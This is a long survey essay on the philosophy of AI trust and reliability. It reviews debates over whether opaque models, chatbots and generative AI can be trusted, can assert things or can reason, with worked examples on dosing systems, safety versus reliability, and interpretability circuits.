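A record covers past cases, but people want to know about the next one. Durán accepts that the next case may differ from past ones. He treats reliability as a propensity, meaning what an algorithm would usually do, and a record as only evidence of it. Duede doubts that this evidence is good enough by itself. Engineers can often train many networks that do equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. Unusual cases are also more common than a bell curve predicts, and a test may contain too few of them.

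Statistics partly answers this worry. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on 1,000 cases chosen at random from those it will actually face. If its true error rate were 0.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the rate is probably lower. This reasoning works however strange some of the cases are, because each answer is either right or wrong. But it doesn't show how bad a rare mistake will be, and it fails if the system later receives a different mix of cases, as Duede fears.

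IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, may have failed for this reason. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgment. He notes that some of IBM's claims for the system were exaggerated, but also concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. A doctor in Copenhagen could therefore have been misled by a genuine record because it came from other hospitals.

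Reliabilism faces what epistemologists call the generality problem. Every output belongs to many classes, and the record may differ from one to another. An alert about a baby in Copenhagen is an output of the sepsis system, an alert, and an output about a Danish patient. The record is 90% for the first class and 32% for the second, and perhaps nobody has measured it for the third. The doctor can't use reliabilism to decide how much to believe the alert until someone picks a class. A narrower class usually fits the patient better but contains fewer past cases.

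An accurate record can also mislead doctors who act on it. Durán discusses a system that predicted pneumonia risk and, correctly according to its data, rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did well because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would take away the care that had kept their risk low.

Finally, someone has to believe the indicators. A simulation that passes its validation tests may use a faulty random-number generator, and the tests themselves may be bad. Durán and Formanek accept that each source of reliability must also be reliable, and say they can't answer where this chain ends. Certifiers don't end it, since users then need a reason to believe the certifiers. But nearly everything people learn from science has the same problem, as Hardwig's physicists show. The problem is a reason to doubt opaque systems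 in particular only if the evidence for their reliability is worse than the evidence people accept elsewhere.

### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede thinks it is at least different evidence. Scientists have long relied on instruments whose workings they didn't understand. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't fully explain how their telescopes magnified, but a stable physical process connected the image with the planet. In the same way, radiation causes a charge in a Geiger counter whatever anyone believes about it. Once people have found the conditions in which such an instrument works, they can rely on the physical process to keep working in those conditions.

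A deep learning model, meaning a neural network with many layers, also runs on physical hardware. But its output depends on the function it has learned, and Duede argues that no law of nature connects this function with the subject it models. He then compares the model with instruments that apply a theory, such as simulations. People are justified in relying on these instruments because they know which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold, but nobody knows this about a trained network.

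The network doesn't fit the category of expert either. A physicist can believe a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but only because somebody can examine the proof. Duede is willing to suppose that a network has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can examine them. Researchers can measure how an output changes when they alter the input and then guess what the network was responding to, but scientists don't assess a colleague's argument that way.

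Engineers can test networks, just as astronomers learned the limits of their telescopes by testing them, but tests of a network are weaker evidence about untested cases. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 22 degrees will almost certainly be right at 21, because mercury expands smoothly. Pritchard notes that a network, however, can describe one picture correctly and go badly wrong about another that looks identical to people. It therefore takes more tests to justify the same confidence in a network, though some number of tests might still be enough.

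Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in believing these models, but he concludes that the justification is of a new kind. He hopes it will come from studying networks by observation and experiment, as scientists study nature. He gives reasons for wanting an account of this justification but doesn't claim to have one. Beisbart is more willing to rely on the record. The network AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data show that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that we are justified in believing that its next prediction is true or an excellent approximation.

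Philosophers also disagree about whether such a record can support trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) takes up a dispute between Baron, who holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI systems if they have sound inductive evidence, and Fan, who holds that opacity rules this out. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. The history of aspirin supports Baron. People took it for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they were surely right to expect it to relieve a headache. But doctors had watched aspirin work in bodies much like those of their next patients. Users of an opaque system would have good reason to want an explanation if they lacked similar evidence about the next case.

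### Pritchard's case against generative AI

Pritchard accepts that generative AI is very likely to answer accurately, but argues that nobody should trust it as a source of information. He considers trust in persons and trust in objects separately.

For persons, he relies on the condition that an informant must believe what it presents, which he thinks generative AI can't do. A liar who accidentally tells the truth has still betrayed the listener. He also uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. A pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons might feel betrayed to learn that she never believed them. He thinks generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar, since it can't disbelieve its outputs either.

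Pritchard says himself that the pupils can and should rely on what the creationist teaches them. His case against relying on generative AI comes from a second argument, which applies to objects as well as persons:

1. To trust a source is, at least in part, to rely on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if its output is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.
3. Generative AI's outputs are not safe, even though most of them are true.
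4. So generative AI is not trustworthy, either as a person or as an object.
5. Knowledge also requires safety, so nobody comes to know something merely by trusting generative AI.

The second premise depends on a difference between safety and reliability. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It is statistically reliable, but it could easily fail. He says skydivers carry a second parachute so that a failure to open could not easily happen.

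The parachute example is unclear because a 99% success rate is terrible for a parachute. Over 100 jumps, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%, and skydivers would refuse it whether or not it had a flaw. Testing the premise requires separating how close a parachute comes to failing from how often it fails. Suppose one parachute nearly fails on every jump but fails only once in a million, while a sturdier one fails once in a hundred because the factory sometimes leaves out the cord. Anyone who couldn't inspect them would be wise to take the fragile one. When deciding what to rely on, the probability of failure seems to matter more than how narrowly the parachute avoids it.

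Pritchard's point about knowledge is stronger. Someone who thinks about the odds can be almost certain that their lottery ticket has lost, but they don't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. They do know once they have read the result in a respected newspaper. Yet a newspaper may misprint a result more often than a given ticket wins, so the difference doesn't seem to be a higher probability of truth. Still, an unsafe belief like this one can be a good guide to action. The ticket holder would be reasonable not to spend the prize money before reading the paper.

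Pritchard supports the third premise with hallucinations, in which a system makes up facts or even the sources for them. A human expert who makes a mistake was at least trying to be accurate. Generative AI usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user objects, so he thinks it was neither confused nor trying to deceive. He adopts Johan Fredrikzon's term "epistemic indifference" for this. Pritchard thinks the system gives true answers by default because it has learned to imitate experts, but it can easily produce false ones in surprising ways.

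However, a thermometer is indifferent to the truth and its readings can still be safe, so indifference can't be what makes the outputs unsafe. The argument has to rest on how easily the errors occur, which may vary by system or subject.

Grindrod's *Computational Beliefs* (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion about an earlier kind of system. Google Maps works out where traffic is heavy from the locations and speeds of phones. If it correctly shows a traffic jam, Grindrod argues, it could not easily have been wrong, because the algorithm would treat the same data in the same way. It would report a false jam only if many phones were crowded together on a clear road. A chatbot that chooses among probable tokens partly by chance is different, because it can give a true answer to a question one time and a false answer to the same question another time.

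### Two systems that are right 99% of the time

Suppose two systems judge whether doses of medicine are safe, and each is right about 9,900 out of 10,000 doses. System K is wrong about every dose for a newborn and right about all the others, and its makers have published this. Nobody has found a pattern in System U's 100 errors.

If a pharmacist asks K about an adult's dose, the answer is safe, because K doesn't make mistakes about adults. If she asks about a newborn, she should ignore the answer, or even believe the opposite. K's overall record of 99% is therefore a poor guide to either question. A reliabilist can explain this without mentioning safety, by sorting the questions into two classes with records of 100% and 0%.

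Sorting doesn't help with U, because every class anyone can pick out has about the same record. Whether U's correct answers are safe depends on why its errors are unpredictable. If U answers partly by chance, any correct answer could easily have been wrong, and the pharmacist doesn't gain knowledge by trusting it. But she can ask again, and if the errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers reduces errors from 100 in 10,000 to about 3.

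If U always gives the same answer to the same question, asking again doesn't help. By Grindrod's reasoning, each of its correct answers is safe, because the algorithm could not easily have answered differently. But the pharmacist can't tell which answers are correct, and asking about a slightly different dose might have produced a wrong answer. Grindrod also quotes a stricter standard from Ernest Sosa, under which an instrument is reliable only if it would not easily give a false answer to any question in the relevant field. U fails this standard for doses in general, while K meets it for adults' doses.

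So the safety argument works against U, at least on Sosa's standard, but not against K within its limits. Since both are right equally often, this difference supports Pritchard's claim that statistical reliability isn't enough for knowledge. It doesn't support a single conclusion about all generative AI, because a model might resemble K on some subjects and U on others. One would have to study its errors to find out.

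The pharmacist may still have good reason to use U. If she would make 300 errors in 10,000 questions without help, she does better to follow U than to rely on herself, even if she doesn't gain knowledge. But to catch all of U's errors, someone would have to check all 10,000 answers, whereas they could catch all of K's by checking only the 100 about newborns.

Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for its output. For example, a user can check a chatbot's factorisation of 2,047 by multiplying 23 by 89, but there is no equally quick way to check that a dose is safe.

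## From 2020: whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

The pharmacist who follows System U relies on it, but many philosophers deny that she could trust it, however good its record became. This became a policy dispute on 8 April 2019, when a group of experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019), which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A system could be all three without having goodwill or being open to blame, and most philosophical accounts of trust require something of that kind. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objected that the experts wanted people to trust the technology itself, not only the people and organisations behind it.

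### Goodwill and responsibility

Ryan lists five components of trusting someone to do something:

1. You are confident that they will do it.
2. You believe they are competent to do it.
3. You are vulnerable if they don't.
4. You may then feel betrayed, and not only disappointed.
5. You think they will do it for the right kind of reason, either out of goodwill towards you or because they are committed to you.

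A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three. Ryan thinks no one can appropriately meet the last two with AI. Someone who acts out of goodwill is moved by the thought that another person is counting on them. Programmers can give a system goals and make it imitate emotions, but Ryan thinks it feels nothing, so nothing it does matters to it. Someone can have a commitment only if it would be appropriate to blame them for breaking it, and Ryan thinks AI can't be responsible for what it does.

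Some theorists drop the last two components and treat trust as a prediction based on past behaviour. AI could then be trusted, but Ryan says this is only reliance. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can rely on him without trusting him, as the client can with the audited tax adviser.

Ryan also worries about how talk of trustworthy AI affects responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for its actions. Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made the decision. After Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that the airline would grant a bereavement discount after the trip, the airline similarly suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot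 was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

That case supports Ryan's view of who should be responsible, but it also suggests that the word "trustworthy" matters less than he fears, because the tribunal could hold the airline liable without deciding whether anyone can trust a chatbot.

Ryan's argument about goodwill depends heavily on feelings. He was writing about narrow AI, or systems built for particular tasks. A chatbot might now answer a question about a drug dose more carefully when the user writes that a newborn's life depends on it. This at least resembles Karen Jones's later condition that a trustworthy party treats being counted on as a reason to act. Ryan can reply that the chatbot still doesn't care about the newborn, but he then needs to show that caring requires feeling and that no such system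 feels anything.

### Wider ideas of trust

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, divides accounts of trust by whether the trusted party must be an agent. If it must, runners who say they trust their phone's battery are either speaking metaphorically or mistaking the battery for an agent. Other accounts allow that the runners literally trust it. Nguyen's is one of these, because it treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can have towards a rope.

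Philip Nickel's 2022 account is closer to Ryan's. In Nickel's view, a hospital that lets a diagnostic system sort its scans trusts the system, because it gives the system discretion over something valuable and expects it to serve its purpose. But if the system fails, he thinks the hospital should blame the people who designed it. He can therefore accept Ryan's view of responsibility and still say the hospital trusts the machine.

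Viehoff doubts that the two sides are describing two kinds of trust, because they also disagree about when people trust each other. Once Kant's neighbours stop checking whether he is on time, they trust him on Nguyen's account but not on Baier's. Someone may also trust a friend's goodwill and still check up on them, which Nguyen's account seems to rule out. Viehoff allows that trust might have several forms with different central examples, but then it is harder to say what the concept is for.

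Viehoff suggests treating the question as a choice about which concept of trust to use. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain what people do, fit feelings such as betrayal and make sense of distrust. He thinks the choice wouldn't matter if everyone knowingly used the same concept. But people use the word differently, and the critics fear that some will credit machines with qualities they lack. He doesn't find the prominent arguments of this sort decisive.

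He also points out a drawback of the narrower concept that its defenders have overlooked. If only agents can be trusted, then only agents can be distrusted. Giubilini, writing on an Oxford University ethics blog, accepts this and says that trust and distrust are both the wrong kind of attitude towards a tool.

Suppose a patient doesn't want a diagnostic system to read her scans. On the narrower view, she can call the system unreliable, but she may have no idea how often it goes wrong. Her real complaint may be that the company behind it has a motive to hide its failures. She can still say that she distrusts the company. The narrower view therefore hardly limits what she can express as long as a person or organisation is behind the system. It would limit her more if she had downloaded the system from an anonymous source.

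### Trusting the makers

Ryan has no objection to trusting companies. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argued in 2011 that trust can spread across a network of people and software, as when someone buys at an eBay auction. Ryan replies that the buyer trusts eBay to deal with fraud and only relies on its algorithms. He borrows their example of an airline, which a passenger can resent for bad service without resenting any particular member of staff. An attitude to the whole therefore needn't extend to each part.

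In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) make the same distinction for science. They would speak of trusting people and organisations but only of relying on models, so that it stays clear who is responsible. Their discussion of AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, shows that scientists can rely on a model's predictions without trusting the company that controls it. Google DeepMind first released the model without its source code, and scientists worried about depending on a large company that could restrict their access. They could have had this worry even if they thought every prediction was correct. Google DeepMind released the code six months later.

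But trusting the maker doesn't settle whether to believe a particular output. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that instrument makers and human speakers vouch for different things. Suppose Sam's thermometer shows that his daughter's temperature is 38.2°C. Its makers may have vouched for their thermometers in general, but not for this reading, and Sam alone is responsible for believing it. If he asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she vouches for that answer. A chatbot's answer reads like Penny's, but the company behind it seems to be in the same position as the thermometer's makers.

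### Can a machine tell anyone anything?

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) examine whether a machine can assert something, or put it forward as true. Pritchard holds that an informant must believe what it presents. Billy Wheeler uses Lackey's example of a creationist teacher to argue the opposite. If the teacher can testify to something she doesn't believe, a machine's lack of beliefs doesn't show that it can't testify.

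Another objection, which Bernard Williams raised in 1973, is that a person can say one thing while believing another, whereas a machine that prints something false has merely broken down. Nickel and Wheeler reply that machines can be insincere by design. A call centre's recording may tell you that you are third in line because its designers think this number will stop you from hanging up. Freiman and Miller accept such cases but don't think a machine must always be capable of insincerity to assert something. They see no good reason to deny that a computer announcing a gate makes an assertion if an airport employee does so by saying the same words over the same loudspeaker.

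They call such outputs quasi-testimony. A machine's linguistic output counts as quasi-testimony if:

- the machine's makers designed it to produce the output in a way that people experience much as they experience testimony; and
- the output conforms to a standard like the one that would apply to a person testifying in the same setting.

The gate announcement and the date that a camera prints on a photograph both qualify. An electrocardiogram doesn't, because it isn't in words. Freiman and Miller also describe quasi-trust, in which users expect the machine to be right because it ought to be, and not only because it usually has been.

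They say "quasi" because they saw four differences between machines and people. Machines couldn't make playful statements, kept to scripts and narrow contexts, made different kinds of mistakes, and had no moral worth. Their example of such a mistake is a driver's card being charged US$81 billion for a tank of petrol. They expected the differences to last as long as machines were digital and ran code, though they added that they might be wrong. They were wrong about the first two, since language models run on digital computers yet joke and move between subjects without a script.

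Chatbots also fit the definition less well than gate announcements do. The airport's engineers can decide what the loudspeaker will announce and check it against the timetable, but nobody at an AI company wrote or approved the chatbot's sentence "8,191 is prime".

Freiman and Miller point out that human messengers don't always vouch for what they say either. In their example, a police officer on patrol wants to know how his wife Betty is. His question reaches her through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and her answer, that she is fine, comes back the same way. The messengers are responsible only for passing it on accurately. The example shows that the person who makes a statement needn't be the one responsible for its truth. But Betty can take that responsibility here because she knows how she feels, and there may be no such person behind a chatbot's statement.

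### Who answers for the answer

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents the resulting problem as a dilemma in which either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think we should take seriously the idea that current chatbots make assertions, but they find the objections to it weighty.

*AI assertion* proposes two requirements. The machine's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. The second is hard to meet even for a model trained to be accurate. You can sanction a colleague who misleads you by no longer believing her, which she has reason to mind. Closing a chatbot's window may lose the company a subscriber, but it is hard to see how this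 sanctions the chatbot.

Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong if those people must be the machine's makers. Suppose you find an old calculator with a lamp that lights up for prime numbers, made by a company that no longer exists. You test it on a thousand numbers of many sizes, and it is always right. You have good grounds for believing the lamp's result for the next number of the same sort, although nobody has vouched for it. Sparrow et al. could answer that you accepted responsibility yourself by testing it. But then their condition is easy to meet, and a careful chatbot user might meet it too.

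Responsibility more clearly affects what a hearer can do about an answer. Suppose a nurse asks whether a dose is safe for a newborn and gets the wrong answer from one of three sources.

| | A doctor (testimony) | A dose calculator (instrument) | A chatbot (third kind of source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she ask for reasons? | Yes. The doctor has to give them or take the statement back. | No. She can only inspect the calculator or test it on other doses. | Yes, but the reasons it gives may have played no part in producing the answer. |
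| Can she complain? | Yes, to the doctor, for telling her something false. | Only to the maker or the hospital, if the calculator was faulty. | To the company or the hospital, if either led her to expect a higher standard. |
| Who is responsible? | The doctor, for this answer. | The maker, for the calculator in general, and the nurse, for believing this reading. | The company, for the system in general. Perhaps nobody has vouched for this answer. |

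The chatbot might still be right more often than the doctor. DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a language model can be a credible expert in the right conditions but not a credible testifier of the ordinary sort. The two claims can be reconciled because people judge an expert largely by competence, but often accept ordinary testimony, such as a stranger's directions, by presuming good faith.

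Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that inventing new categories helps much. He suggests modelling a chatbot as a human testifier without claiming that it is one, just as scientists use one system to model another. For instance, the nurse could ask what she would need to know about a human adviser with the same record. This works for questions about accuracy but would mislead her about complaints, because there the differences between a chatbot and a person matter.

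### When nobody understands the instrument

Hardwig concluded that scientists must trust one another, and Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls the general position the necessary trust view. Her argument is that opaque AI doesn't fit it:

1. Scientists unavoidably depend on work that they can't check themselves.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust whoever is responsible for the work.
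3. They may use an instrument that they don't understand, provided that someone they can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody can fully understand an essentially opaque AI system, not even its developers.
5. So nobody can take full responsibility for it, and the scientists who depend on it have nobody suitable to trust.

The physicists at Stanford could depend on cameras they didn't understand because someone else on the team understood them. If an opaque neural network had picked out the charmed particles, no one on the team would have understood how it did so.

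Koskinen finds the necessary trust view convincing, so she treats this as an unsolved problem for philosophers, not as proof that the science is bad. She considers three possible solutions. Philosophers could settle for reliability or a weaker kind of trust, but they would be ignoring the reasons to think scientists need the stronger kind. They could treat AI systems as something like team members, but the systems couldn't be held responsible. Or they could count a scientist and an AI system as a single extended agent, but then the scientist would be vouching for a part of that agent whose workings she can't inspect.

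Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, first limits the argument's scope. Many machine-learning methods, such as small decision trees, are easy to follow and often do as well as deep networks on well-organised data. His main objection is to the move from step 4 to step 5. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding how it works inside, but it could also mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do this without fully understanding the system's inner workings.

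Peters gives two examples of people being responsible for things they don't fully understand. Parents don't fully understand why their three-year-old son does what he does, and his brain is more complex than any existing AI, but they are commonly liable if he damages something. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, and may sincerely give reasons for a conclusion they reached in some other way. If taking responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own results. Peters thinks science has peer review, training and replication because scientists' understanding of their own thinking is limited, and that developers and independent auditors can provide similar checks for AI.

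The example of the scientist is a strong objection to step 5, but the example of the child is weaker. If your son breaks a window, your liability gives your neighbours someone to claim from, but no reason to believe him when he tells them the temperature. Scientists who use an opaque network need to know whether its results are true, so only the reliability requirement in Peters's second definition helps them. They still face the question that divided Duede and the reliabilists, which is how well tests on past cases support a network's next result.

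Peters partly concedes another difference between a scientist and a network. A scientist who has explained her method can act on the explanation next time, whereas people have to adjust the network from outside. He thinks it is enough that the developers can do this, which is plausible as long as somebody notices when the network needs adjusting.

### What people mean by trusting AI

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the dispute has lasted so long because philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor. They have never agreed on what that factor is. A rational assessment of reliability doesn't explain why a frightened child trusts a parent, and goodwill doesn't explain trust between colleagues who care only about one another's competence. Those who say that AI can't be trusted take one of these contested accounts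 of trust between people and apply it to machines. Ferrario thinks this is a choice they have to justify.

Ferrario proposes treating trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. Suppose two pharmacists appropriately rely on the same dosing system, but one checks every answer and the other checks one in a hundred. The second gets the same help with much less monitoring, so her reliance is more efficient, and by Ferrario's definition she trusts the system more. Researchers could measure trust defined this way, which would help a field whose experiments have used the word inconsistently. But the account leaves out betrayal and goodwill, and Ferrario expects that some philosophers will never accept it for that reason.

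*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a psychology review, concludes that people mean several things by "trust". Someone who trusts an AI tool may think it performs well, be willing to rely on it when unsure, think it is sincere or good, or simply use it. A person can trust a tool in one of these senses but not in another. In one study across several cultures, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either.

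The review separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. It also describes a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The moon is so dependable that sailors plan their departures around the tides it causes, so "I trust the moon" should sound natural if trusting something only meant relying on it. The participants apparently saw AI as more like a social agent.

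This is evidence against Ryan if his claim is about how people use the word "trust". It isn't evidence that AI has goodwill, any more than people's anger at a computer shows that the computer meant to annoy them. Everett and colleagues likewise note that people may treat AI as something that can be trusted even if the philosophers are right that it can't.

### Is it only a dispute about words?

One way to test whether the disagreement is verbal is to drop the word "trust" and see what is left to argue about. Ryan and Nickel can then agree that a hospital depends on its diagnostic system, that it should expect the system to do its job, and that the designers are to blame if it doesn't. Their disagreement about this case is therefore verbal, although the choice of word may still affect whom patients blame.

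Much of the dispute about assertion looks similar. Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. If so, language models assert things in one sense but not in another, and someone can consistently accept both claims.

Two disagreements would remain even if nobody used the word "trust". The first is whether anything matters to the machines. The second is whether a good record is enough grounds for belief, or whether somebody must also understand the process and answer for it. Koskinen and Peters would still disagree about the second.

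The editor of a physics journal might have to take a side. Suppose physicists repeat the Stanford experiment and use a deep network to identify charmed particles from tracks too faint for people to judge. The network has done well on simulated tracks, independent auditors have confirmed the tests, and the developers accept responsibility for the result, but nobody can say what the network responds to. If responsibility requires full understanding, as Koskinen's argument assumes, the editor should not publish the result as established, though the physicists could still offer it as a hypothesis for another experiment to test. If Peters is right, the editor only needs to check that the simulated tracks were enough like the real ones before publishing the result as a finding.

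## From 2021: whether language models reason

A journal editor can judge a particle-detecting network by the tests it has passed, without deciding whether it reasons. That question is harder to set aside for a language model, because it produces what look like reasons. In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings together words from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning.

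The part about meaning is close to the worry behind Searle's Chinese Room. The part about stringing old text together is a claim about how the models work, and researchers can test it. Its crudest form, that the models only retrieve stored text, is false. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each remark in a giant database of possible exchanges and printing the stored reply. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't work like this. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

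A more careful sceptic says that models solve only those new problems that closely resemble ones in the training data. A model trained on thousands of word problems about apples may solve a new one about pears but fail on a problem with the same structure in an unfamiliar form.

### A language model as a Markov kernel

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states the sceptical view mathematically. Let X be the set of all texts short enough for a model to take in at once. A Markov kernel κ assigns to each text x in X a probability distribution over the next token, κ(· | x). The next token depends only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. Since that state is the whole text x, the model can still use information from thousands of tokens earlier.

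If a model were logical, changes that make no logical difference to a text should make little difference to its predictions. Let T be a group of such changes, for example swapping the order of two premises. The model is approximately invariant under T if, for every change t in T,

d(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each token. Suppose a text states two premises that imply 8,191 is prime, then ends with "so 8,191 is". With the premises in one order, the model gives "prime" a probability of 0.97, "composite" 0.02 and "odd" 0.01. With the premises swapped, it gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The distance is half of 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 0.07, so the model fails if ε is 0.05.

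Højer adds a second condition for rules such as modus ponens. Whenever y follows from x by the rule, κ(y | x) must be at least 1 − δ and must stay so under the changes in T. The smaller δ is, the more closely the model follows the rule.

His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is thinking about something logically and systematically.
2. A language model is a Markov kernel, which training fits to the patterns in a body of text.
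3. Nothing in this training forces the kernel to respect logic. If ε and δ are small, that is because the text contained the right regularities.
4. So the apparent reasoning of a language model is statistical regularity, and the model does not really reason.

Højer prefers to say that models perform "inference" in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, which has little to do with what Boghossian was trying to define.

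The second premise gives this conclusion little support, because many ordinary computers fit the same description, including ones that apply modus ponens. Take a small computer running a logic program that reads P and "if P, then Q" and prints Q. As long as its input has a maximum length, it too is a Markov kernel, one that gives Q a probability of 1 and everything else 0, with ε and δ both equal to zero.

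A kernel records only which outputs follow which inputs, and how often. Two machines can have the same kernel even if one applies a rule and the other looks up every answer in an enormous table. Højer calls a language model's kernel implicit, and asks whether the complicated operations behind it should change how we think about what the model computes. The logic program is a reason to think they should, since those operations distinguish applying a rule from looking up an answer.

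### What training aims at

The third premise is more promising, and it is true of some models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, defend something like it for base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and the plausible continuation may be wrong. Good textbooks contain wrong answers, followed by explanations of the mistakes. So a base model given a multiple-choice question might write "C" and then explain why C is wrong. This could be an excellent continuation, and it would be odd to mark it as a failed attempt at the question.

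In posttraining, engineers train the model on instructions paired with successful responses, or reward it for correct answers, so correctness becomes part of what the training measures. Chan and colleagues set aside whether this produces genuine reasoning. But posttraining undermines the third premise as Højer uses it. Although he mentions the later training, his argument about the kernel considers only how well the kernel fits a body of text.

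Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that because pretraining rewarded a model for predicting tokens, the trained model only predicts tokens. Similarly, natural selection favoured our ancestors who left more descendants, but that is a poor description of what a person's brain does when they work out their taxes.

Højer can reply that rewarding correct answers in posttraining makes logical consistency more likely but doesn't guarantee it. But people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either, and if reasoning required ε to be zero, hardly anyone would ever have reasoned. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work on rational choice is Højer's source for the idea of invariance, showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

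### Rules that work for any content

The operations behind a kernel can differ in kind. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a computational step faithful to content if true inputs make its output true, or at least likely to be true. A content-specific step is faithful only because of what its particular inputs and outputs are about. For example, a network that maps certain images to the label "train" does well because those images tend to show trains, which doesn't help it label cherries.

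A non-content-specific, or content-general, step is faithful whatever its inputs are about. Shea's example is the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies". The same step works for trains and cherries. A model that outputs "8,191 is prime" might have learned to connect that number with the word "prime", which would be content-specific, or it might run trial division, which works for any number.

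The verdict depends on the level at which we describe the network. Every neural network multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. At that level it treats all inputs in the same way, as Searle's rulebook does. Shea's distinction concerns a higher level, where patterns of activity across many units stand for things such as trains. He thought that a basic deep network mostly performs content-specific steps at this level, but that networks can learn to perform steps that are not content-specific.

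A procedure can be uniform without being logical. Chan and colleagues discuss a circuit (a part of a network that produces a particular behaviour) that earlier researchers found in a base model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It finds the names, suppresses the one that has occurred twice and outputs the other, "Mary". The same procedure works for any pair of names.

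Now apply the same procedure to two arguments:

| Text | Terms that occur twice | Term that is left | Is the conclusion valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. Therefore, all dogs are … | dogs, mammals | animals | Yes |
| All dogs are mammals. All cats are mammals. Therefore, all dogs are … | dogs, mammals | cats | No |

The procedure gets the first argument right by luck. It ignores content, but it leads from true premises to a falsehood as readily as to a truth. Someone who tested a model only on arguments of the first form could easily conclude that it had learned logic.

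Another simple circuit, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) counts induction heads among the non-content-specific computations of language models. After "Abe is a sparrow", an induction head can complete "Abe is a" with "sparrow", and it can do the same with other names. But this only repeats a premise. To conclude that Abe flies, the model has to combine two premises, so induction heads are weak evidence that it can reason.

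### Looking for rules inside a network

Researchers look for general rules in two stages. They first train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature, such as a variable's value, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information. But the network might not use it, so they then change the activity and see whether the output changes to match.

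Suppose a network reads the program "a = 7; b = a; c = b" and has to give the value of c. Researchers find the activity that links b to a and change it to link b to another variable, whose value is 4. If the network now answers 4, it was using that link. If the same intervention works for other letters and numbers, the computation doesn't depend on the particular variables or values.

Millière and Buckner report that in 2025 Wu and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on such programs. Parts of the network followed the chain of assignments by passing information from one position in the text to another, whatever the variables and values were. Early in training, the network relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content, and the general mechanism developed later. So learning from examples can produce general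 rules, though this was a small network with a very tidy task.

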